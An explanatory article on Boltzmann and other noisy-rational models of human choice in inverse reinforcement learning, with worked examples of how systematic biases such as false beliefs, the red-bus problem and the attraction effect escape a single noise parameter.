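# Noisy-rational models of human choice and the systematic biases they miss

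## What is a noisy-rational model of human choice?

A noisy-rational model of human choice is a mathematical model that assumes people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace such models in economics back to the 1970s and show that machine learning researchers later arrived at nearly the same formulas by a different route. Researchers in both fields use them to infer what people want from what they do. The usual form in machine learning is the Boltzmann model, also called Boltzmann rationality, softmax or logit choice. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe it as the most common way to model people as pursuing a reward, but point out that it fails when people make systematic mistakes.

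Two hypothetical commuters show what "systematically" means here. Each cares only about time and chooses between a 30-minute train ride and a 40-minute drive on 200 mornings a year. The first knows both times but is sometimes half asleep, and drives on 30 mornings. An observer who counts the trips correctly concludes that the train suits this person better. The second remembers the clear-road mornings best, believes that the drive takes 25 minutes, and drives on 170 mornings. An observer who counts these trips wrongly concludes that driving suits this person better, and another year of counting only makes the observer more confident.

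The first commuter's errors are noise, because they follow no pattern and make up a minority of the choices. The second commuter has a systematic bias, a repeated departure from the best choice in the same direction, so averaging over many choices does not remove it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what this person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would guess that the student misjudged the work. An observer who allows only for random error has no basis for that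 guess. The student may have underestimated the time and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

### Utility and risk

Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

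*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) gives the example of a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. With even odds, the gamble pays €75 on average. A person whose utility is the number of euros prefers the gamble and is risk-neutral. If a person's utility is instead the square root of the number of euros, the sure €50 has a utility of about 7.1, while the gamble has an expected utility of half the square root of 150, or about 6.1. This person takes the €50, and would take any sure sum above €37.50. They are risk-averse, meaning that they give up average payoff in return for certainty, because each further euro adds less utility than the one before. If each further euro added more utility, they would be risk-seeking. A person's risk attitude is how much average payoff they will give up to avoid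 uncertainty, or to gain it.

A risk-averse person can turn down the gamble every time without making a mistake, because refusing it can maximise their expected utility. Expected utility theory comes into question only when no single utility curve fits a person's choices.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes between reading expected utility theory descriptively, as an account that explains or predicts how people decide, and normatively, as a standard for how they should decide. Behaviour that departs from the theory is evidence against the descriptive reading but not the normative one. For inferring goals from behaviour, the descriptive reading is the one that matters, because the inference starts from what people actually do.

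### Reward, policy and Q-value

Most behaviour is a chain of choices in which each one sets up the next. Researchers describe such chains with a few standard terms:

- A **state** is the situation a person is in, such as a junction at 8:10.
- An **action** is something the person can do there. It leads to a next state, possibly by chance.
- A **reward** is the number that says how good each step is for the person, for example minus one for every minute on the road.
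- A **discount factor** γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.
- A **policy** is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. An optimal policy has the highest expected total.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and playing well ever after. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

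where s′ runs over the possible next states, P gives their probabilities, and the maximum is over the actions a′ open to the person there. Suppose a side street costs 5 minutes and then leads, with even odds, to a clear road (10 more minutes) or to a jam. In the jam the driver can sit it out for 30 minutes or turn back and lose 35, so good play means sitting it out. Without discounting, the side street has a Q-value of −5 − ½·10 − ½·30 = −25. If the main road takes 28 minutes for certain, its Q-value is −28, and the side street is the better action by 3.

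Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward from observed behaviour. The inferred reward can then guide behaviour in situations that the record of past actions does not contain. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers modelled drivers' routes by fitting a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better on a global measure of route quality.

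When IRL is used to learn a person's preferences, the inferred reward needs to be the true one. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to imitate a skilled demonstrator, as long as the imitation works.

Either way, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed link between a person's reward and their behaviour. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. It fails on real data because an optimal policy generally picks the same action every time in a given state. If someone usually takes the train, the model gives a single morning in the car zero probability, unless train and car are exactly equal in value. Adding noise to the model gives such choices a nonzero probability.

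### The Boltzmann rule

In the Boltzmann model the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). For option a,

P(a) = exp(β·v(a)) / Σ exp(β·v(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. In a chain of choices the value v is the Q-value. The number β is the rationality parameter, which sets how closely choices follow value.

Suppose two options are worth 2 and 1. At β = 0 both exponentials equal 1, so each option gets half the choices. At β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the better option gets 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. At β = 3 it gets 95%, and as β grows without limit its share approaches 100%. With two options, the formula for the better option's share simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value, so adding the same amount to both options changes nothing. The table gives the share of choices that go to the option worth 2.

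| β | Other option worth 1 | Other option worth 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% |

The right-hand column shows that the model predicts more errors when two options are close in value, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) singles out as a point in its favour. It also shows that errors lose little value on average, because large losses are rare. As long as β is above zero, even a very noisy person chooses the better of two options more than half the time.

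The size of β means little without the scale of the reward, because choices reveal only the product of the two. Multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With reward in minutes, a β of about 0.17 reproduces the half-asleep commuter's 170 train mornings, while with reward in hours the same commuter has a β of about 10. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that it is meaningless to talk about the "right" β until the scale is fixed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that instead of estimating β, earlier work often left it out, which sets it to 1, or chose it by rule of thumb.

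Interpretations of the noise differ. Economists usually assume that the person chooses optimally, for reasons the observer cannot see. On this view, the commuter drove that day because of a heavy suitcase. Rawat and Rust explain that Bayesian IRL instead treats the variation as error in optimising. The two interpretations can give identical probabilities for a single choice. In a sequence of choices, it matters whether people anticipate their own mistakes, and *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a variant in which the Q-value already accounts for them. A driver who expects to miss a turning later would then rate a complicated route lower from the start.

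The Boltzmann rule is one of several noisy-rational models, though its exponential form has more than one independent derivation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, which are common in marketing research. In these models, a person's utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses whichever option has the highest utility at that moment.

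### Standard IRL and risk

Standard IRL, then, assumes that people maximise the expected sum of their rewards, with noise added. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call the maximisation part the field's central assumption. It implies that people are neutral to risk in total reward, because two policies with the same average total are equally good, however widely the totals spread.

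If reward is measured in euros, the sure €50 in the earlier example has a value of 50 and the gamble has a value of 75. A β of 0.04 gives the gamble 73% of the choices, and no β takes it below half. So if someone chooses the sure €50 four times out of five, noise cannot explain it. The learner can still fit these choices by changing the reward. If the reward is the square root of the payment, the sure option has the higher value, and a β of about 1.5 gives it the required 80%. But the inferred reward then includes the person's risk aversion, and nobody can tell that apart from the person's goals.

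This repair fails when the story changes slightly. Lazzati and Metelli suppose that the person faces the same choice after already collecting €1,000, and they expect that most people would now take the gamble. This expectation rests on intuition, not measurement, but ordinary expected utility can explain it. If utility is the square root of the total, a person with nothing prefers the sure €50, while a person with €1,000 values the gamble at 32.8 and the sure option at 32.4. A sum of separate rewards cannot reproduce the switch, because the €1,000 adds the same amount to both options and so leaves the model's choice probabilities unchanged.

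One could include the running total of reward in the state, but Lazzati and Metelli warn that the number of states can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. They prefer to keep the reward for the task and add a separate utility curve over its total. If the curve is a straight line, the model reduces to standard IRL, and when nothing is random, the curve makes no difference.

Standard IRL also typically assumes that people optimise against one fixed set of probabilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) object to this assumption in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that people who face unclear odds act on distorted probabilities.

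### The claim under test

The person who gambles only with €1,000 in hand still maximises expected utility, and a richer model of the same general kind can accommodate them. People who depart from expected utility itself pose a more serious challenge. Chan and colleagues list several ways in which research has found that people do this or fall short of their best choice, including giving disproportionate weight to what comes soon, an illusion of control over chance events, and loss aversion. Random decision noise is one item on the list. Prospect theory, the best-known formula for how people actually make risky choices, belongs to this line of research. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a learner with a fixed β treats all such departures as "uniform stochastic noise".

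The second commuter may follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, with a β of 0.35 per minute, but mistakenly believe that the car is 5 minutes faster, which gives the 170 mornings of driving. A learner who knows the true times and knows that the commuter wants to save time can fit this behavior no better than with β = 0, a coin toss, which predicts 100 such mornings. Ghosal and colleagues make the general point with simulated people who apply the Boltzmann rule to distorted values. Such a person is not Boltzmann-rational about the true reward for any β above zero. A learner who does not know the reward can fit the 170 mornings perfectly by concluding that the commuter likes driving.

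Suppose local radio then reports for a month on traffic jams in another part of the city. People tend to judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The commuter comes to believe that the drive takes 45 minutes and switches to the train. The road and the commuter's wish to save time haven't changed, but a learner that fitted the first month's choices would have to conclude that the commuter's tastes had reversed.

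Defenders of the model can reply that it can be useful without being true. Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues give this some support. Estimating β from data, instead of using the default of 1, improved the inferred reward for some biases, though the result was often still much worse than that of a learner given the bias. The claim under test is that human departures from expected utility are patterned and depend on context, so one noise parameter cannot describe them. For that to hold, the departures must recur in a definite direction, and they must shift with the setting while the person's goals stay the same.

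## Why is the exponential rule used, and how is a reward inferred from it?

Under many possible rules, people choose the better option more often. For example, a person could take the better of two options 85% of the time, however far apart their values are. The Boltzmann rule uses an exponential to make this percentage depend on the gap in value. Researchers have derived the exponential from four different starting points.

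### Four routes to the formula

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If a commuter takes the train four times as often as the car, the ratio stays at four to one when a bus line opens. Each option can then be given a weight equal to its odds against a fixed reference option. Because these odds are the same in every set of options, an option's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in the set. The exponential follows from one more requirement, that adding the same amount to every option's value leaves the probabilities unchanged. A given difference in value must then always multiply the odds by the same factor, and among smooth functions only the exponential does this. For the half-asleep commuter, who took a 30-minute train over a 40-minute drive on 170 of 200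 mornings, each minute saved multiplies the odds by 1.19.

Luce's axiom describes a pattern in people's choices but doesn't explain it. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden offered an explanation with a random-utility model. In this model, each option has a value plus a term for factors the observer cannot see, such as a heavy suitcase, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the unseen terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly.

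Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this in a few lines. The chance that a Gumbel variable with its peak at v falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − v))). The chance that several independent ones all fall below x is the product of such terms, which has the same form, so the best of the rivals also has a Gumbel distribution and can be treated as a single rival. The chance that one Gumbel variable exceeds another independent one is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the first variable's peak minus the second's. This is the two-option Boltzmann rule with β = 1. More widely spread private terms mean a smaller β. To reproduce the half-asleep commuter's 170 train mornings, each private term needs a standard deviation of about 7.4 minutes.

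Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive but explain that it saves a great deal of computation, since normally distributed terms, for example, yield no such formula. They say the same of the assumption that private terms are independent over time, which would fail for a commuter whose broken leg affected their choices for weeks.

The maximum-entropy derivation follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that one should pick the most even distribution consistent with what one knows, because any other assumes something one does not know. Entropy, −Σ p·log p, measures how even a distribution is. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this principle to a person who settles for "good enough", when the observer knows only how far the person's average reward falls short of the best.

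Suppose a commuter has three routes of 30, 40 and 50 minutes and loses an average of 1.5 minutes a day compared with always taking the fastest. Shares of 85%, 15% and 0% would fit, and so would 92.5%, 0% and 7.5%. The most even distribution that fits is the one that maximises entropy, with a multiplier β on the average reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(a) = β·v(a) + constant, which is the exponential rule. The shares are then 86.6%, 11.8% and 1.6%. Each extra ten minutes divides the share by about 7.3, so β is about 0.2 per minute. A smaller average loss would give a larger β.

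Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the maximum entropy principle to IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described each route by features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and required the model's average feature counts to match those of real drivers. Of the distributions over routes that meet this requirement, the most even one gives each route a probability proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the route's features and the weights θ define the reward.

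When outcomes involve chance, their method used an approximation that favours gambles, because it weights each action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that could follow. Suppose a side street takes 15 or 35 minutes with even odds, while the main road always takes 25. At a β of 0.17 per minute, the approximation sends 74% of drivers down the side street, although the average times are equal. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced a version for information that arrives step by step. Rawat and Rust explain that this version counts only the randomness in the driver's choices, whereas the earlier one also counted the randomness of the traffic, which caused its bias towards risk. The corrected version sends half the drivers down each road.

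A person may also choose imprecisely because finding out which option is better takes effort. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, whose 2013 work Cundy and Filan summarise, consider someone who starts out indifferent between the options and must use information to move away from indifference. This person maximises average value minus 1/β times the information used. The calculation and the answer are the same as for maximum entropy, but 1/β now represents the effort needed per unit of information. The half-asleep commuter acts as if one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, took 4 minutes to get. Compared with tossing a coin, taking the train every day would save 5 minutes on average, but the information would take 4, leaving a net saving of 1 minute. Taking it on 85% of days saves 3.5 minutes and the information takes about 1.6, leaving a net saving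 of about 1.9 minutes.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the same formula in 2015 for a person who decides how much to learn about the options before choosing. Rawat and Rust point out that this result covers only a single decision. In a sequence of choices, people also learn as they go, so the model would have to track their changing beliefs.

Kang proves that the Gumbel model and the entropy model, on matching scales, give the same probability to every sequence of states and actions, so behaviour alone cannot show which is right. The difference still matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. An assistant that booked the train that day would do harm if the commuter drove because of a suitcase, but would help if the commuter was half asleep.

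The agreement between the four derivations is not strong evidence about people either. Inferring goals with any of them also requires assuming that the value in the exponent is what the option is really worth to the person. In every version, that assumption is false for the commuter who wrongly believes that the drive takes 25 minutes.

### From choices to a reward

Suppose a person chooses A over B 8 times in 10. To infer how much better A is for them, a learner can proceed as follows:

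1. Propose a gap in value and a β, and compute the probability p of choosing A.
2. Compute the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under that proposal. Here it is p⁸(1 − p)².
3. Repeat for other proposals, and either keep the one with the highest likelihood or combine the likelihoods with prior beliefs.

| β × gap | Share of A | Likelihood of the ten choices |
|---|---|---|
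| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0059 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0051 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.0015 |

The likelihood peaks where the model's predicted share equals the observed 80%, which happens when β × gap = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The data determine only this product, not β or the gap individually. A gap of −1 with a β of −1.39 fits equally well, and it describes a person who prefers B but tends to pick the worse option. Jeon and colleagues include such "anti-rational" people in their account of the formula, but in practice researchers exclude them by assuming that β is positive, so even the direction of the inferred preference depends on an assumption.

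More choices between A and B give a more precise estimate of the product but cannot separate β from the gap. With 80 choices of A in 100, the 95% range for the product is about 0.9 to 1.9, compared with about −0.2 to 2.9 before. Adding a third option reveals relative gaps. If the person also chooses A over C 19 times in 20, the product for that pair is ln 19 = 2.94, so C lies about 2.1 times as far below A as B does. The overall scale is still set by convention. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) takes β as given and requires the rewards to add up to a fixed number.

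Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It combines the likelihood with a prior, which is the probability the learner gives each possible reward before seeing any choices. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that A is worth 1 more than B or 1 less, and starts out 99% sure that A is worth less. With β set to 1.39, the ten choices are 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely if A is worth more, so the learner ends up about 98% sure that the person prefers A. With β set to 0.5, the same choices are only about 20 times as likely if A is worth more, and the learner is still about 83% sure that the person prefers B. The assumed β determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence. Realistic problems have too many possible rewards to search completely, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled rewards at random in proportion to their probability.

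In a chain of choices, the Q-values depend on the whole reward function, so the learner has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward to compute the likelihood. Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the reward weights in the direction given by the observed feature counts minus the counts the model predicts. If real drivers make fewer left turns than predicted, the learner lowers the reward for left turns, and it stops adjusting when the counts match.

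Ziebart and colleagues used this procedure on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted 22 feature weights to a fifth of the rest, and tested the weights on the other 7,403 trips. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that takes the fastest route. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the real one on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. These gains in prediction are moderate, and they do not establish that the weights represent what the drivers cared about.

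An inferred reward can reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour exactly, but it describes a driver who has no destination and likes each turn for its own sake, so it can't be used to find a sensible detour if a road closes. Restricting the reward to a few known features, as in the taxi study, removes much of this ambiguity. Observing the same person in environments that work differently can remove more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still expect some ambiguity to remain in all but very narrow domains.

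### Noise over actions and noise over whole trajectories

Ramachandran and Amir's model applies noise to each action. At each junction, a driver compares the available turns, assuming perfect driving afterwards, and sometimes picks a worse one. Maximum-entropy IRL applies noise to whole trajectories, so the driver chooses among all complete routes.

Ziebart and colleagues compare noise over trajectories with noise over actions, using three equally good routes between two places. Two of the routes share their first stretch and then split, while the third is separate from the start. With noise over trajectories, each route gets a third of the trips. With noise over actions, the driver first chooses between two equally good turns, so the separate route gets half the trips and the other two get a quarter each. These shares change on the return journey, because the routes branch in a different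 order. More generally, noise over actions can make the best plan less probable than a worse one that passes through fewer junctions.

Noise over trajectories can still be described junction by junction if the Q-values use (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q) over the possible continuations instead of the value of the best one. This quantity is larger when there are several good continuations. Two equally good ones add (ln 2)/β to the value of the shared stretch, which gives it two-thirds of the trips. This bonus makes sense in McFadden's terms because a driver with two ways to continue can take whichever suits them better that day.

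The choice between the two models mattered less in the taxi data than in the example. The action-based model predicted 77.3% of the distance, 1.5 percentage points less than the model over whole routes.

Neither model can represent a mistake repeated out of habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* describes someone who walks to work by the same longer route four days in a row. If the learner already knows that this person wants the shortest walk, the trajectory model gives the shortest route the same probability on the fifth day as on the first, because it treats errors on different days as independent.

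### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

People reveal preferences in many ways besides acting on their own behalf. Jeon and colleagues extend the Boltzmann rule to these cases and call the result "reward-rational choice". A learner needs to specify which options the person was choosing from and which robot behaviour each option stands for, and can then apply the usual formula to the rewards of those behaviours.

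| Feedback | The person's options | The behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two behaviours on display | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Every way to push the robot's arm | The planned motion, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, with equal probability |
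| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The comparison row is also the usual starting point for training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs.

Listing the options matters most when taking an instruction literally would mislead. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still could have said so, and the formula accounts for this because that instruction is among the options. The same reasoning applies to traces of past behaviour. If people could have taken a short cut across a carpet and the carpet is still pristine, they probably wanted to keep it clean.

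Since every kind of feedback now has a likelihood, a learner can multiply the likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind. Jeon and colleagues tested a simplified version with error-free feedback in small simulated worlds, where the learner could ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better for fine adjustments later.

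This inference can go wrong because the learner usually has to guess which options the person is choosing among. If someone does not know that the robot has an off switch, a learner that assumes they know will interpret their inaction as approval. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Skalse and Abate cite later work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong set of options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

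### What speaks for the model

The model is easy to compute with. It has an explicit formula for every probability, and in maximum-entropy IRL without chance events, a search for the most likely reward can't get stuck at a false local maximum. The model also needs little data when the reward has few unknowns. The taxi study learned its 22 weights from about 1,850 trips. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* contrasts this with imitation learning, which copies behaviour directly and typically requires collecting data for a long time in the environment where the copy will operate.

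Occasional errors distort the inferred reward only slightly. If someone picks A eight times and B twice, a Boltzmann learner infers that this person prefers A and sometimes picks B by mistake.

Finally, a reward can carry over to new environments. If a bridge closes, a record of past routes is of little use to drivers who always crossed it, but a planner can still use the learned costs of turns and road types to find another route. According to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, predictions in new environments are accurate when people are close to optimal. But when people erred consistently, the Boltzmann model predicted their actions no better than random guessing in some of the paper's experimental environments.

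## What patterns of choice can the Boltzmann model not produce?

Suppose a learner already knows what a person wants, so that the reward is fixed and only β is free. Dividing the Boltzmann formula for option a by the formula for option b cancels the sum over all the options and leaves

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (v(a) − v(b))).

The right-hand side contains only β and the gap in value. In the model, therefore, people never choose the worse of two options more often than the better one, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, and the difficulty of comparing the two has no effect. In a sequence of choices, a person's past errors also don't help predict the next one. These limits hold for every β from zero upwards.

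### No steady majority for the worse option

If a is better than b, the ratio above is greater than 1 for any positive β and equal to 1 when β is zero. The best of n options therefore gets at least 1/n of the choices, and no other option gets more. The same is true of whole trajectories when the noise applies to them.

The commuter who drives on 170 of 200 mornings because they falsely believe the car is faster far exceeds this limit. Even with β at zero, the chance of 170 or more drives in 200 is below one in 10²⁴.

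People can also choose the worse option most of the time without holding a false belief. Cundy and Filan point out that people plan using familiar skills and do not search through everything they could physically do. They imagine a taxi driver who knows the way to a workplace next door to a landmark, and so reaches the landmark by driving to the workplace first. They also describe someone crossing a city who weighs a taxi against walking and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. If it is, the Boltzmann model gives the bicycle the highest probability, but this person never takes it.

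### Red buses and blue buses

Under Luce's axiom, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between two options don't depend on any third. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* suggests checking this by fixing two options, adding or removing others, and seeing whether the log odds between the two change. The check needs at least three options, since there must be a third to add or remove.

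The best-known counterexample goes back to an objection by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. A commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. All three options have the same value, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/3, down from 1/2 for the car. But the blue bus gives the commuter no new reason to give up the car, so a more sensible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. With ten identical buses, the model would leave the car only 1/11, or about 9%.

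In McFadden's random-utility version, the mistake comes from giving every option its own independent random term, so each added bus is another chance for some bus to have the highest utility that morning. But whatever makes a bus attractive on a given day, such as a broken car radio, applies to both buses equally.

McFadden's 1978 nested logit model addresses this problem by sorting similar options into nests, which the modeler must define in advance. The person chooses a nest and then an option within it, and the Boltzmann rule applies at both stages with different rationality parameters. If μ is the parameter for choosing between nests and β is the parameter within the bus nest, two buses that are each as good as the car together weigh 2^(μ/β) times as much as the car. When the two parameters are equal, the weight is 2 and the car's share is 1/3, as in the Boltzmann model. When μ is half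 of β, the car's share is 41%, and as μ/β approaches zero, it approaches 1/2.

### LESS: counting similar trajectories together

That decision is difficult for a robot watching people move. An arm's possible motions form a continuum, so every motion has near-duplicates. A path through open space has many more of them than a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles. The Boltzmann model therefore assigns more of the probability to open space simply because it contains more paths.

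Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that corrects for this crowding. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where R(ξ) is the reward of trajectory ξ, with β absorbed into its scale, and s(ξ, ξ′) is the similarity between ξ and another trajectory ξ′, measured on features such as distance from an obstacle. The sum runs over all trajectories, including ξ itself. In the bus example the car has a crowding of 1 and each bus has a crowding of 2, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

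They tested the model on 77 people recruited online, who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short paths, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right. The other group saw these two paths plus two more of the same length on the right. Both groups also saw a bad path through the obstacle, as an attention check. People's preference for going left had to be measured, so they estimated it from the first group, 47.5% of whom went left. Each model then predicted the second group's choices from this figure.

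| | Share going left |
|---|---|
| First group, one path on each side | 47.5% |
| Second group, Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| Second group, LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Second group, observed | 41% |

The observed share differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group had only 37 people, so a 95% range for their true share is about 25% to 56%. The test also treated the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from 40 people. The result is good evidence that people do not count paths the way the Boltzmann model does, but weaker evidence that similar paths count as exactly one. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

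Crowding affects inference as well as prediction. A Boltzmann learner learns too little from a demonstrated path in a crowded region, because it counts many good alternatives that the person passed over, and too much from one in a sparse region. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each kind of simulated person, Bobu and colleagues found that each model inferred the reward better when the simulated people followed that model. The advantage of LESS in practice therefore depends on whether real people choose the way it assumes.

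They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, participants had to keep it away from a laptop. No computer can list every possible motion of the arm, so a learner has to work with a random sample of them. For the laptop task, the rewards inferred from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under the Boltzmann model when the samples held 10, 30 or 100 motions. The difference disappeared with 300 or 1,000 motions. When the learner combined everyone's demonstrations, the rewards varied less under the Boltzmann model at the smallest sample size. This experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

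### The attraction effect

Adding a blue bus changes the odds between the car and the red bus, but it doesn't raise the share of either. The Boltzmann model also rules out such an increase, because a new option adds a positive term to the denominator and so lowers every existing option's share. The requirement that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular is called regularity. It is weaker than IIA, and every random-utility model satisfies it, whatever the distribution of the noise, as long as the new option leaves the existing utilities unchanged. This is because a new option can replace an existing one as the option with the highest utility, but it can't move a different existing option into that position.

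In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported choices that violate regularity. Suppose a shop sells a good, expensive wine and a plain, cheap one, and customers split evenly. The shop then adds a decoy that is slightly worse than the good wine and costs slightly more. Hardly anyone buys the decoy, but the good wine's share rises, perhaps to 55%. No β can produce this attraction effect, and neither nested logit nor LESS helps. LESS even moves the prediction in the wrong direction, because the decoy resembles the good wine and crowds it.

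*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists reports of the effect in choices between gambles, movement planning, consumer choice and the foraging of slime mould. Researchers dispute how robust it is in people. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, and separately Yang and Lynn, tried to replicate it with consumer goods. Both teams found it only when the products were described by numbers, such as a price and a quality score, and not when people saw pictures. A later study with films found no effect.

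Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, argue that many failures to find the effect come from unsuitable decoys. A decoy has to be clearly worse than one option without being clearly worse than the other. The paper uses shapes that people compare by size, where there is a right answer and taste plays little part. If the options are a 10-by-5 and a 5-by-10 rectangle, a 10-by-4 decoy is equally inferior to both for anyone who compares areas, because its area is 40 and theirs are both 50. It looks suitable because it matches the first rectangle in width and falls short only in height.

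Sixty-seven students first compared shapes in pairs, and specially designed stars gave a much stronger asymmetry than rectangles. In groups of three arranged in a triangle, the stars then produced an attraction effect and the rectangles produced none overall. This supports the explanation, but it also means the effect needs rather particular conditions. The film study is a harder case for the explanation, because it met all the conditions known at the time.

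The best evidence from ordinary life comes from Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*. They analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British supermarket chain, using ratings from a wine app to measure quality. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was better and the other cheaper, and inferred what else was on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. When the other wines were on average both worse and more expensive than one wine in the pair, preference shifted towards that wine by roughly 1%.

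That is a small error for a model of wine shopping. The measure compares the two wines only with each other, so it tests IIA but not regularity. Shops also do not stock their shelves at random. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (2025) reports that, in the laboratory, the effect is larger when the presence of a decoy better predicts the outcome people want. Some of what looks like an error may be a reasonable response to a cue, but the Boltzmann formula still cannot express it.

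### Hard comparisons

The value gap is all that counts for the error rate in the Boltzmann model. Consider three phone plans for a customer who uses 10 GB a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $3 | $40 |
| B | $10 | $4 | $50 |
| C | $30 | $1 | $40 |

A and C both beat B by $10, so the model predicts the same rate of mistakes for A against B as for C against B. But it is easy to see that A is better than B, since the monthly fee is the same and the data are cheaper, while comparing C with B requires multiplying and adding.

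*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) measures the ease of a comparison by dividing the total difference in value by the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. For A and B this is 10 / (0 + 10) = 1, the highest possible value, which means there is no tradeoff. For C and B it is 10 / (20 + 30) = 0.2.

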